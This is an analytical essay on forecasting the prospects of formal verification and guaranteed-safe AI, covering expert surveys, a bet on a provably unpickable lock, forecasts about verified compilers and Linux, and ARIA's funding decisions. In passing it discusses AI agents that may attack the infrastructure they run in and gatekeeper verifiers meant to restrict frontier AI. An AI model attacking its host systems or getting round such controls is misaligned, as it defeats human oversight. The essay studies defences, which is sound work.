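Researchers in computer security have been considering a narrower use of formal methods. In June 2026, Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a study for RAND, an American research institute. They examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a Society Speaks page for public debate on the subject. This infrastructure is ordinary software, such as operating systems and the programs that manage access to a model. Verifying it belongs on rungs 1 and 2, which cover verified components and large verified programs.

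*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published the following month, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues that AI agents may attack the systems they run in, and that proofs could secure a substantial share of the vulnerable components without eliminating every risk. Formal verification used to be far too laborious, but the agenda predicts that AI coding agents will make it practical.

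O'Brien and colleagues' survey covered some of this work under other names. "Access control and interface hardening" included small, verifiable interfaces to protect a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. "Weight security and key management" included formal verification of how a system handles its encryption keys, and scored 4.50 and 3.25. Only four people rated each area, but they were surer that their areas were important than the provable-safety group was about its own, and somewhat less hopeful about what $10 million could do.

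These judgements are compatible with a low opinion of guaranteed-safe AI, and Hatfield-Dodds holds both. Proving that an AI can't read a file requires a model of the computer, which people designed and can inspect, while proving that an AI's actions won't hurt anyone requires a model of everything those actions might affect. So when security researchers call verification important, perhaps we should raise the odds for rungs 1 and 2, but their approval is weak evidence about rung 4.

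*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) is older but had a more distinguished panel of 130 experts, including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It asked them 30 questions about the past, present and future of formal methods in research, industry and education. These experts are well placed to judge the cost of proofs, but they answered before AI could write proofs. Their expertise in formal methods also gives them no special insight into whether a model of a cell membrane or a power grid can be good enough.

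### Asking for a probability

A better survey would name an event, a date, and a test that outsiders can use to check whether the event happened. "Significant, measurable progress" can mean a published paper to one expert and a working power grid to another, and no later observation will settle who was right. With a more specific question, experts would all be forecasting the same thing, and others could later score their forecasts.

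The organisers also need calibration questions to judge whose probabilities to trust. These are questions whose answers they already know or will learn soon, such as whether AI agents will finish the proof of a certain program by next June. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated expert calls 90% likely will happen. The organisers can give more weight to experts who do well on these questions, or at least less weight to those who are usually too confident.

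Calibration works poorly for very small probabilities, which is a problem here because the hypothetical £100 million programme breaks even at 1%. Suppose an expert gives a 1% chance to each of 20 independent events. The chance that none of them happens is 82% if she is right, and 98% if the true probability of each is only 0.1%. Either way, the organisers will most likely see no events and learn almost nothing about whether her estimate was ten times too high.

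Splitting the event into steps and asking for the conditional probability of each partly solves this. An expert who puts rung 4 at 1% may give individual steps probabilities between 20% and 80%, and a few dozen calibration questions can show whether she is reliable in that range. The organisers can also send each step to people who understand it. Power engineers could judge whether a world model of the grid is adequate, and former regulators could judge whether anyone would require its use. Each group would have to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, because otherwise the product would be too low. The organisers should also ask some experts for the final probability directly, to see how far the two methods differ.

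After answering once, the experts should see each other's reasons and have a chance to revise. Researchers at RAND developed a procedure of this kind, the Delphi method, during the Cold War. The experts answer privately, a moderator circulates the reasons without names, and everyone answers again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest follow-up workshops to explore the reasoning behind people's ratings.

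The argument between Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro over DNA synthesis shows how exchanging reasons can reveal that experts are answering different questions. One man had in mind a proof about biology, and the other a proof about a machine. If a questionnaire had collected only their probabilities, they would have seemed to disagree hugely about one event. If a moderator had clarified the wording, they might still have disagreed, but about whether a machine limited to approved sequences would be useful.

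Experts can also move their estimates closer together out of politeness or fatigue, so the organisers should publish the answers from every round. They should also publish the full distribution, so that funders can see where an average comes from. If half of a panel says 20% and the other half says 0.01%, the average is about 10%, which no one on the panel believes and which comes almost entirely from the first half's answers.

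### Three draft questions

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) suggests an event for rungs 1 and 2. It describes Keystone, a project funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to build software that passes users' queries to a language model and returns the answers, with machine-checked proofs that the software is correct. Businesses and governments depend on such software, and a fault could let one customer interfere with another whose queries run on the same chip. A question could read:

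1. By 31 December 2029, will a company with at least one million users serve a language model through software that has a machine-checked proof that no user can read or alter another user's queries? Two outside teams must rerun the proof and confirm that the company's machines run the code that it covers.

Experts should estimate separately how likely it is that somebody completes the proof and, if somebody does, how likely it is that a company of this size uses the software. If many of them expect the proof to be completed but nobody to deploy the software, a funder could do more good by paying for adoption than for further proofs.

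For rung 3, the question should also reveal what money would change:

2. Suppose that funders spend £100 million on guaranteed-safe AI for power grids between 2027 and 2031. By 31 December 2033, will an operator with at least 10,000 customers have run an AI controller for a full year with a published world model, a published safety specification and a proof that the controller has at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of cutting off a hospital? Independent engineers must recheck the proof and find that the year's readings stayed within what the world model allows. What would your answer be if funders spent nothing further?

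The difference between an expert's two answers is meant to be her estimate of what the £100 million would achieve. But funders would probably spend that much only if early results looked good, so an expert asked to suppose that they do might give a higher answer even if she thought the money itself would achieve nothing. The instructions should therefore tell her to imagine that a coin toss decides whether the funders pay.

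Rung 4 needs the most careful wording, because both the domain and the AI could otherwise be trivial:

3. By 31 December 2035, will one of the three AI developers with the most computing power let its most capable model control a power grid, a water supply or a DNA synthesiser only through a verifier that checks every action against a published world model and safety specification? Independent auditors must submit 1,000 unsafe actions, drawn at random from a large set that the developer has not seen, and the verifier must reject them all.

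If the verifier rejects all 1,000, the auditors can be 95% confident that it would pass fewer than 0.3% of the actions in that set. But they learn nothing about dangers they didn't think to include.

For this question, experts should give a separate conditional probability for each step up to adoption. They should also estimate the probability that an AI able to cause a catastrophe will exist before the verifier is in use. Without that estimate, a success in 2035 could count in favour of the original plan even if it came five years too late. Nobody can score the answers for nine years, so the organisers would have to rely on the same experts' accuracy on shorter-term questions, including the one about serving software, which would resolve six years earlier.

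## Reading odds from bets and dated forecasts

Unlike survey respondents, people who bet lose their stake if they are wrong, so the odds they accept are some evidence of what they believe. The best-documented bet about guaranteed-safe AI concerns a lock.

In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro listed a "provably unpickable mechanical lock" among the projects they wanted someone to attempt. Engineers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, then prove that no pick could open a particular design. Hatfield-Dodds, who doubts that anyone can write an adequate world model or safety specification for most physical systems, predicted in the comments that nobody would try, or that the attempt would fail at design, at manufacture or when a lockpicker tested the lock. He offered to bet up to $10,000 at odds of up to 10:1 and called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall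 approach". Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

Omohundro declined to bet. He said he was claiming that such projects should happen, not that they would, and that he saw no huge barriers to them. We can infer little from this about the probability he assigns to success.

### The terms

Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof doesn't cover picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist. If a lock meets all three requirements, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds. If nobody credible tries, or if it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, the bet is neutral and each man gives half his stake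 to a charity they agree on.

| Outcome | Goldhaber | Hatfield-Dodds |
|---|---|---|
| A verified lock exists on time and survives | +$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| No such lock exists, or someone picks it | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Neutral | −$500 | −$5,000 |

Goldhaber questioned requiring three copies of the lock, because even one prototype would be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds replied that if there were only one, a contestant might bend a part of it a few hours into the challenge, and Goldhaber accepted the requirement. They also agreed that the proof must cover at least 1,000 different keys, and that the lockpickers can study the design beforehand so that the lock doesn't survive only because its design is secret.

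They did not define "pick". One commenter asked whether a custom-built device that works the mechanism in some surprising way would count. Another answered that finding a good definition is a large part of the verification problem, so an arbiter should judge whichever definition the proof uses. The arbiter, Raemon, who is on the team that runs the forum LessWrong, said he didn't know the field well and would probably defer to a majority vote of his colleagues.

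Goldhaber later told Hatfield-Dodds that his probability had fallen below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how far AI alone might get. The thread shows no settlement or verified design since then. Unless someone has been working in private, Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win on 31 December 2026, a year before the lockpickers' deadline.

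### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that Goldhaber wins, and ignore the neutral outcome for now. In thousands of dollars, his expected gain is

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

Goldhaber's expected gain is positive if p is above 1/11, or 9.1%. Hatfield-Dodds's expected gain is the negative of this, so he profits on average if p is below 9.1%. If both men cared only about the money, Goldhaber's probability was above 9.1% when he accepted and Hatfield-Dodds's was below it.

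Now suppose that the bet has a probability n of ending neutrally, and that each man counts his gift to charity as a loss. The conditions become

Goldhaber: 10p − 0.5n − (1 − p − n) > 0, so p > (1 − 0.5n)/11

Hatfield-Dodds: (1 − p − n) − 10p − 5n > 0, so p < (1 − 6n)/11

With n at 5%, Goldhaber's limit is 8.9% and Hatfield-Dodds's is 6.4%. Hatfield-Dodds's limit moves much further because a neutral result costs him $5,000, five times the most he can win. If both bettors thought p was 7.5%, each would expect to lose money to the charity. With n at one in six or more, Hatfield-Dodds couldn't expect a profit even if he was certain that Goldhaber wouldn't win.

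If each man instead values a dollar given to the charity as much as a dollar of his own, a neutral result costs neither of them anything. Both limits are then (1 − n)/11, or 8.6% if n is 5%. Hatfield-Dodds probably put n well below 5%, since a neutral result requires somebody to get most of the way to a verified lock, and he doubted that anyone would start.

Goldhaber's later statement of "below 10%" is too vague to show whether he would expect to make money on the bet. Ignoring neutral results again, he would expect to make about $45 at 9.5% and to lose $780 at 2%.

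### What the stakes don't reveal

A bet only puts a limit on each side's probability. Hatfield-Dodds should have accepted these odds whether he thought the lock had a 5% chance or a 0.001% chance, even though those differ by a factor of 5,000. To narrow down his estimate, someone would have to offer him worse and worse odds until he refused.

Even the limits are uncertain when the stakes are small, because people also bet for publicity, for friendship or to show that they are serious. A newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI discussed this bet in August 2024, and Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he expected to feel good about it whichever way it went. If Goldhaber valued the attention and goodwill at $300 (an invented figure), he should have accepted at any probability above 6.4%. If he valued them at $1,000, we can't infer anything about his odds from his acceptance.

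A bigger problem is that the bet depends both on whether anyone will try to build the lock and on whether it can be built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Goldhaber first saw a 40% chance of a serious attempt and a 50% chance that such an attempt would succeed. His overall probability would be 20%. If six quiet months lowered the chance of an attempt to 10%, his overall probability would fall to 5%, even though he was just as confident that a lock could be built. The reason he gave for his update fits this pattern, because it was about projects not having started, not about locks.

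Hatfield-Dodds had said he was happy to discuss making bets conditional on a registered attempt. With that condition, the bet would be off if nobody registered, and the odds would apply only to whether a serious attempt would succeed. The two men would also have needed to require a minimum budget, or a hobbyist with a hopeless design could have triggered the bet.

The bet will probably end without a lock, and that result should hardly change anyone's mind about physical guarantees. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that strong proofs about simple physical devices are already practical. If they are, she gives a 10% chance that someone would finish the lock in time, and if they aren't, 0.1%. When no lock appears, her 50% should fall only to 47%. A lock that survived the experts would have raised it to 99%. So the bet could have produced very strong evidence for guaranteed-safe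 AI, but it was never likely to produce much against it.

### Irving's three forecasts

Geoffrey Irving's forecasts are about software and chips, where people are certainly trying. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence, and 80,000 Hours introduced him in an interview as the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. In June 2026 he gave each of these outcomes a probability above 80% by the end of 2027:

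1. Proofs of correctness exist for clang and gcc, two of the most widely used compilers for the language C.
2. Linux has no memory errors, which are bugs that let a program read or change memory it shouldn't.
3. A major company has verified a whole chip internally.

He added the caveat that AI will write part of the specifications.

Kleppmann (2025) predicts in the headline of *Prediction* that verification will go mainstream, but the headline has no date or percentage, so it can't be scored. Irving's forecasts have both, and they are bold given that even CompCert, a verified compiler far smaller than clang or gcc, took three person-years.

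AI has since made it easier to write a verified compiler from scratch. Levine (2026) shared the abstract of a paper on Axon, a new compiler for which Anthropic's Claude Code wrote all the code and all the proofs in Lean. Levine thought it "a wee bit aggressive" to claim that such proofs remove the need for testing. A new compiler can also be designed to be easier to prove correct, but doing the same for clang or gcc would require their developers to agree to large changes.

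Other researchers verify the machine code that a compiler produces, so that, as with seL4, nobody has to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip 2026) describes a machine-checked proof that covers a Linux process running one complete program. Anthropic also worked on compiled code when it proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library. If this method keeps improving, Irving's first forecast could fail because people no longer need a verified gcc.

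The Linux forecast probably matters most for security. agarriga (2025), in *Is memory-safe Linux within reach?*, classed 81% of the kernel vulnerabilities reported in 2025 up to that point as memory corruption, compared with about 70% for ordinary C and C++ code. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* reports the first theorems about the driver that Android apps use to communicate with system services, which runs on more than three billion devices. That driver is written in Rust, a language that already prevents most memory errors, but Rust makes up only a little over 90,000 of Linux's roughly 40 million lines. Klaus (2026) describes the company's next step, an approach to the kernel's C code that has found a defect. Going from a few parsers to the whole kernel by the end of 2027 would require an enormous acceleration, though AI agents have recently achieved several such accelerations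 in mathematics.

### How much the AI-written specifications matter

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on how philanthropists could use formal methods against AI-enabled hacking, argues that specifications are the hard part of verifying existing software. Much of what a program is supposed to do exists only in old emails, bug reports and people's memories. An AI agent without access to them won't know what to prove, and even the people who run the program may not know everything it does.

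Adam Chlipala, a formal-methods researcher, replied that this won't matter much in the long term. He gave the example of engineers who want to replace one control program in an old nuclear plant whose designers are no longer available. He would have AI redesign the whole plant around a simpler specification, which is to produce electricity safely. According to another reply, specification is easy if people choose the right boundary. Nobody knows how to specify all of Linux, but "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it" is a short specification, and any proof of it has to account for the relevant parts of Linux.

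Irving's caveat therefore applies more to his compiler forecast than to his kernel forecast. The absence of memory errors has a short, general definition that experts can check once and use for the whole kernel. A correct compiler has to preserve the meaning of every program, and proving that it does requires definitions of what every construct in C means and what every machine instruction does. If AI writes thousands of lines of those definitions and makes a mistake, even a flawless proof may allow gcc to produce wrong code.

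### The chance that all three come true

If each of the three forecasts has a probability of exactly 80%, the chance that all three come true is between 40% and 80%, depending on how their failures overlap. It is 40% if no two can fail together, because their 20% chances of failure then add up to 60%. It is 80% if they always fail together, and 0.8³, or 51%, if they are independent.

The true figure is probably above 51%, because all three forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. Reed (2026), in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, reports that Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but allows that it might take 10 to 20. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 75% chance of fast progress, and that each forecast has a 95% chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 35% chance if it isn't. Each forecast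 then has an 80% chance overall, and the chance that all three come true is 65%.

### Scoring the forecasts

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The rule rewards honesty, because someone who believes q and states f has an expected score of

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

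which is lowest when f equals q.

When Irving forecasts 80%, the score is 0.04 for each event that happens and 0.64 for each that doesn't. Someone who gives every event 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecasts that come true | Irving's average score at 80% each |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.64 |

One failure would leave him barely ahead of someone who always says 50%. But three successes wouldn't prove much about his judgement, since fast AI progress could explain all of them. Because "above 80%" is a range, it seems fair to score him at 80%, the least he committed to. If he had said 95%, he would deserve a better score for three successes and a worse one for a failure.

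Anyone who wants to score these forecasts should settle the rules now, while nobody knows the answers. For the compilers, that means naming a version of clang and of gcc and specifying which optimisations the proof must cover. For Linux, it means deciding whether the absence of memory errors requires a proof. agarriga discusses Fil-C, which checks a program's use of memory while it runs. A kernel built that way could be free of memory corruption without anyone having proved a theorem about it. The chip forecast is the hardest to settle, because a company could verify a chip and never tell anyone, or announce that it had done so and never show the proof.

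The rules also need to define what counts as a proof. de Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding faults in Lean's proof checker. Lean's developers responded by shipping four additional checkers, and one command now runs a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one of these checkers and proved it consistent, under close supervision. A sensible rule would require every checker to accept the proof, which takes little effort, and would also require people outside the project to read the specification.

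### Which results would change the odds on the higher rungs

Proofs for clang, gcc and Linux would be major achievements on rungs 1 and 2, which cover verified software, but would do little for rung 4, where a verifier limits what frontier AI may do. They would mostly confirm that proofs take little effort to produce, a step that made little difference to the product of the five probabilities. Failure might be more informative, because if AI agents still can't verify a compiler by the end of 2027, the estimated probability for that step is too high.

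The chip could matter more, depending on what the proof covers. In the comments under *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro says that chip companies have long supported formal methods but have concentrated on digital logic. He says this misses attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring rows. He thinks a full defence will probably need a model of the memory chip's electromagnetic and material physics. Coopersmith (2026) similarly wrote on a security mailing list that formal proofs gave no protection from the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, because processors did not behave as modelled.

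A proof about digital logic alone would therefore be another success for rung 2. If the proof also covered the physics, and attackers failed to get around it, forecasters should raise their odds that people can build adequate world models, at least for small devices they designed themselves.

Irving, who has a doctorate in computational physics, gave 80,000 Hours a general reason for optimism about such models. He said physicists can write a theory of steel beams without a theory of the underlying physics, and that this works across many scales. Omohundro used the same example to argue almost the opposite. An adversary who can tamper with how the beams are made can invalidate the engineer's assumptions, so a proof against adversaries has to model those weaknesses too. The lock would have tested this on an object small enough to hold, but unfortunately nobody seems to have tried it.

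The compiler and Linux forecasts could still help estimate the odds on another of the five steps, whether specifications capture the harm. Each would need a follow-up question on whether anyone will find, within a year of the proof, a fault that the specification should have excluded. If AI-written specifications survive a year of attacks by hackers and other AI systems, the odds on that step should rise somewhat. If they fail even for compilers, whose purpose everyone agrees on, it would be hard to trust a specification that defines harm to people.

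## Inferring a funder's odds from its spending

ARIA has put £59 million behind its Safeguarded AI programme, so it presumably thinks success is likely enough to justify the spending. An outsider can estimate the probability ARIA assigns to success, but first has to assume how much success would be worth.

### The lowest odds that justify a budget

If a programme costs C and its success would bring benefits worth V, a funder that expects at least to break even must put the probability of success at C/V or higher.

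ARIA hasn't published a value for V, but Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for the programme gives a rough scale. He wanted applications that could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year if people mastered them. Suppose, for illustration, that success would bring £300 million a year for ten years. Without discounting, that is £3 billion, and the break-even probability is

£59 million / £3,000 million = 2%

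If other organisations would have produced nine tenths of the benefit anyway, the programme accounts for only £300 million of it, and the break-even probability is 20%. A delay in the benefit also raises the break-even probability. Elsewhere in the thesis, Dalrymple discounts future returns at 5.33% a year. At that rate, if the first £300 million arrives six years from now, the whole £3 billion is worth about £1.76 billion today. The programme then breaks even at 3.4% if it gets full credit for the benefit, and at 34% if it gets a tenth.

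If success were worth £1 trillion, perhaps because it helped prevent a catastrophe, the programme would break even with a 0.006% chance of success. The same budget is therefore compatible with almost any probability unless the value of success is specified.

Even then, C/V is only a lower limit on the probability. On the £3 billion assumption, ARIA could have put the chance of success at 3% or 90%. The size of the budget doesn't narrow this range much, because a funder decides how much to spend by how much each extra pound would help. Another £1 million is worth spending if it raises the chance of success by at least 0.033 percentage points. A funder who was 90% sure that the first £59 million would work might see no use for more money, while one who put the chance at 3% might want to spend far more.

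The lower limit also assumes that the funder commits all the money at once, and ARIA didn't. Before choosing who would receive £18 million for machine-learning research, it paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to ARIA's funding page. Suppose a £5 million first stage would show for certain whether the other £54 million would succeed. The first stage is worth paying for if

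p × (3,000 − 54) > 5

which is true for any p above 0.17%. Real trials are less conclusive, so the limit for a staged programme lies somewhere between 0.17% and 2%.

### What success meant in 2024 and 2026

Dalrymple organised the original programme around three objections. Sceptics said that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, that training an AI to meet such a specification wouldn't be competitive, and that nobody would use the result. ARIA planned to answer them with a modelling toolkit, a verified AI controller that beat uncertified ones in simulation, and an organisation using such a system in production. He wrote that any one of these demonstrations would make the programme valuable, and that all three together would reveal a viable path to safe transformative AI.

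The chance that at least one of the three demonstrations succeeds can be very different from the chance that all three do. If their chances were independent and equal to 40%, 20% and 10% (invented numbers), the chance of at least one success would be 57% and the chance of three would be 0.8%. Pairing the 57% with £3 billion of benefits would also be a mistake, because most of that money depends on somebody using the system.

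Version 2.0, which Ammann (2026) published in May after becoming director, has a different aim. Success in the narrow sense now means producing credible examples, and the toolkit needed to produce them, before the programme ends in 2027.

| | 2024 thesis | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | AI that improves on existing operations in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid | Formal methods with AI on consequential systems, starting with cybersecurity |
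| Wider aim | A consensus that powerful AI should work only through gatekeepers | Cheaper verification that makes society more resilient |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled |
| Tooling | A language for world models and specifications, with a proof checker | A toolkit with a wider scope, plus the £18 million |
| Applications | Two to four full teams in domains such as energy or supply chains | Eight cybersecurity projects so far |

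ARIA also dropped its planned second call for applications in physical domains, according to its programme page. The first-phase teams can finish their work. One interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The new cybersecurity teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each system they verify.

The original programme aimed at rung 3 (a guaranteed controller in one physical domain) as a step towards rung 4 (a guarantee that limits what frontier AI may do), and its successor aims mainly at rungs 1 and 2 (verified software). Ammann still looks for benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so the illustrative 2% applies to both versions, but in each case it is the minimum probability of a different event. We therefore can't conclude from the unchanged £59 million that ARIA's confidence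 in the original event is unchanged. By 2026 ARIA had also spent part of the money, and only the unspent part should count in deciding whether to continue.

Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. If she is right, the benefits will arrive later and ARIA will deserve only part of the credit, both of which raise the break-even probability.

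Neither thesis gives a probability that the programme will succeed. The 2024 version assumes probabilities of an AI accident, but as inputs to a model of international competition. A footnote justifies 50% as the least confident starting point when the only outcomes are an accident and an aligned AI. Version 2.0 describes the programme as a set of bets about a moving target and doesn't give odds for any of them.

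ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, contains the closest thing to stated odds. He recalled telling colleagues that ARIA would "more likely than not" choose none of the teams competing for the £18 million, but this forecast was only about the selection process. He hadn't realised that ARIA could stop so close to the application deadline until its chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive quickly agreed. Without that conversation the competition would have continued, and an outsider might have read the spending as confidence.

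### Faster AI

Ammann gives two reasons for the change of plan, and they affect different steps of the argument for rung 4. One is that frontier AI progressed faster than ARIA expected. Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear by default.

This should raise the probability that proofs become easy to produce, and perhaps the probability of an adequate world model, since the £18 million would have partly funded AI that helps experts build one. It should lower the probability that everything is ready in time.

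AI progress also made the £18 million less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan has a 10% chance of success if the right AI abilities exist and none otherwise. At first, the abilities have a 30% chance of appearing by default and a 90% chance if ARIA funds a team. The team raises the plan's chance of success from 3% to 9%, which is worth £180 million if success is worth £3 billion. Then AI progress raises the default chance to 88%. The team now raises the plan's chance of success only from 8.8% to 9%, which is worth £6 million, a third of what the team costs. ARIA should cancel the team even though the plan's chance of success without it has almost tripled.

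So the cancellation is not evidence that ARIA became pessimistic about the technology. If anything, it suggests the opposite.

The same reasoning may now apply to the toolkit that received the £18 million. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of the code that implements Signal's encryption. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, and people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the project took four weeks. The project doesn't fully reach rung 2, because it covers only the encryption and not the whole app. But if AI companies can do this with Lean and tools they build themselves, ARIA's share of the eventual benefit could be closer to a tenth than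 to the whole, and 20% may be the more relevant break-even figure.

ARIA's programme page describes another effect of faster AI. ARIA had hoped that developers might not openly release AI with dangerous uses, but it now considers that hope disproved. A gatekeeper can't restrict someone who has downloaded a dangerous model, because they don't have to go through it. Engineers could still put gatekeepers on power grids and DNA synthesisers, so open release mostly reduces the value of reaching rung 4, not the chance of reaching it.

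### Less hope of an international agreement

The other reason is that timely international consensus on using gatekeepers has become less likely. This lowers the probability that gatekeepers will be adopted if the technology works. It doesn't affect whether anyone can build a good world model or write a good specification.

In the 2024 thesis, adoption was supposed to follow from the research. Dalrymple modelled two powers that each choose between unrestricted AI and AI with guarantees. The guaranteed kind earns only a fraction a of the normal economic return for T years, until people have ended the period of greatest danger. With a yearly discount factor γ of 1/1.0533, a power that takes the safe route keeps this share of the value of unrestricted AI:

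γᵀ + a(1 − γᵀ)

Dalrymple supposed that people currently expect the safe route to take 30 years and to earn 3% of the normal return in the meantime, which gives a share of 23%. After a successful programme, they would expect it to take 13 years and earn 6%, which gives a share of 54%. The model, which also includes the risk of accidents, implies that the powers wouldn't even want to cooperate in the first case, but that in the second, cooperation is rational for each as long as the other cooperates too.

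The programme was therefore meant to affect adoption by changing what governments believed. ARIA's loss of hope could mean that a convincing demonstration won't arrive in time, or that governments wouldn't agree even if they saw one. Only the second would lower the probability of adoption given technical success. Dalrymple's remarks in July 2026 about China's reasons to keep racing suggest that he, at least, believes the second.

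We can illustrate the size of these effects with the invented optimist from the earlier calculation, who gave the whole chain a 6.8% chance. Suppose faster AI raises her probability that proofs will be easy to produce from 0.95 to 0.99 and her probability of an adequate world model from 0.5 to 0.6, but halves her probability that everything is ready in time from 0.6 to 0.3. Her estimate for the whole chain falls to 4.3%. If the loss of international agreement then lowers her probability of adoption from 0.4 to 0.1, her estimate for the chain falls to 1.1%.

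A power company can install a guaranteed controller without an international treaty, so the second reason should hardly change the odds for rung 3. ARIA's decision to drop the call for physical applications lowers those odds because fewer people will try, but it doesn't change the chance that a well-funded attempt would succeed.

### Paying for an informative failure

Inferring the odds from C/V assumes that failure is worth nothing. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a project whose funder rejects that assumption. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) conceived and funded the project. Galois, working with the AI company Math, Inc., is trying to verify about 1,200 lines of C code in the Linux kernel that perform the handshake for WireGuard, a widely used system for private network connections. In the handshake, two computers establish who they are and agree on encryption keys.

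Researchers had already proved results about WireGuard's design. WireGuard's *Formal Verification* lists several, including one by Benjamin Dowling and Kenneth Paterson, who had to work with a slightly altered version of the protocol because the real one didn't fit the standard model. These proofs don't show that the C code follows the design. High Voltage is meant to prove that code people actually run follows the design and is free of memory errors.

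Galois is using mature tools in the proof language Rocq, while Math, Inc. is attempting the same task in Lean, whose tools are newer. If they succeed, they will have a proof and a template for other software. They plan to document exactly where the tools or the AI fell short if they fail, and Galois calls either outcome a win. Neither Galois nor RAND appears to have published a result by early December 2026.

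If failure has a value F, the break-even probability becomes

(C − F) / (V − F)

We can infer almost nothing from RAND's decision to fund High Voltage about the odds it gives to a successful proof, because a failed attempt could also be valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project costs $1 million and a proof would be worth $10 million. If failure is worth nothing, the project breaks even at a 10% chance of a proof. If failure yields a good account of the obstacles worth $500,000, it breaks even at 5.3%. If that account is worth $1 million, the project covers its cost even with no chance of a proof.

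The two routes should make a failure more informative. If Lean fails and Rocq succeeds, Lean's newer tools are probably the cause. If both fail at the same point, the cause is more likely to be the C code, the specification or the AI. But it would be hard to attribute the failure to AI in general now that Google DeepMind has verified Signal's encryption, which seems a comparable task.

### Money from philanthropists

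Philanthropic money may have helped pay for High Voltage, but the donors probably didn't choose it. RAND says donors support much of CAST's research, which the centre often initiates itself. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists gifts from Longview and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and gifts that Coefficient Giving recommended.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to the Technology and Security Policy Center. According to Longterm Wiki, this was CAST's earlier name. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* also records about $1 million from Tallinn to the same centre through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. These gifts are evidence that the donors trusted the centre, but not of the odds they gave guaranteed-safe AI, which neither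 Coefficient Giving nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to have published.

Some philanthropists are at least considering funding work on verified software. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that several organisations have asked its author how to fund such work. The paper explicitly doesn't claim that formal methods solve AI safety in general, so a large grant based on its advice would be a bet on rungs 1 and 2.

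### Why a grant may be missing

The lack of large philanthropic grants for guaranteed controllers does not necessarily mean that funders think the idea is hopeless. The table shows four invented funders who each decide not to make a £10 million grant.

| Funder's reason | Chance of success the grant would add | Value of success | Expected value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 0.01 percentage points | £3 billion | £0.3 million |
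| Small prize | 10 points | £50 million | £5 million |
| Money from elsewhere | 0.1 points | £3 billion | £3 million |
| No suitable applicant | 5 points, if someone could do the work | £3 billion | £150 million, if someone could do the work |

From outside, all four look the same. The funder who expects money from elsewhere might even put the overall chance of success at 30% and think that ARIA has already paid for the best projects. ARIA's cancelled award is a real example, since anyone who saw only the cancellation could easily have mistaken it for a sign of a low opinion of the technology.

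A lack of applicants is a plausible explanation in this field. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* expects that hiring someone to lead such work will be hard, and doing so quickly very hard. The most senior researchers are often sceptical of AI, and younger professors can't easily leave their universities. Adam Chlipala replied that funders should look at ordinary university groups. He would bet that a single American research group trains people for this work better than all AI safety fellowships combined. If he is right, there are some suitable applicants whom funders haven't reached.

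A funder who agrees with Dalrymple that the risk of an AI catastrophe has fallen sharply may also think success would be worth less than before. Other people have moved to more modest goals. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) used to have "GSAI", for guaranteed-safe AI, in its title. Its author dropped the term partly because it sounded like science fiction, and saw more to gain from relatively easy and uncontroversial work that nobody would otherwise do.

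A funder may have made grants that are not public. The newsletter's author, for example, has a grant for communications and strategy on AI security through formal methods, and has not revealed who paid for it.

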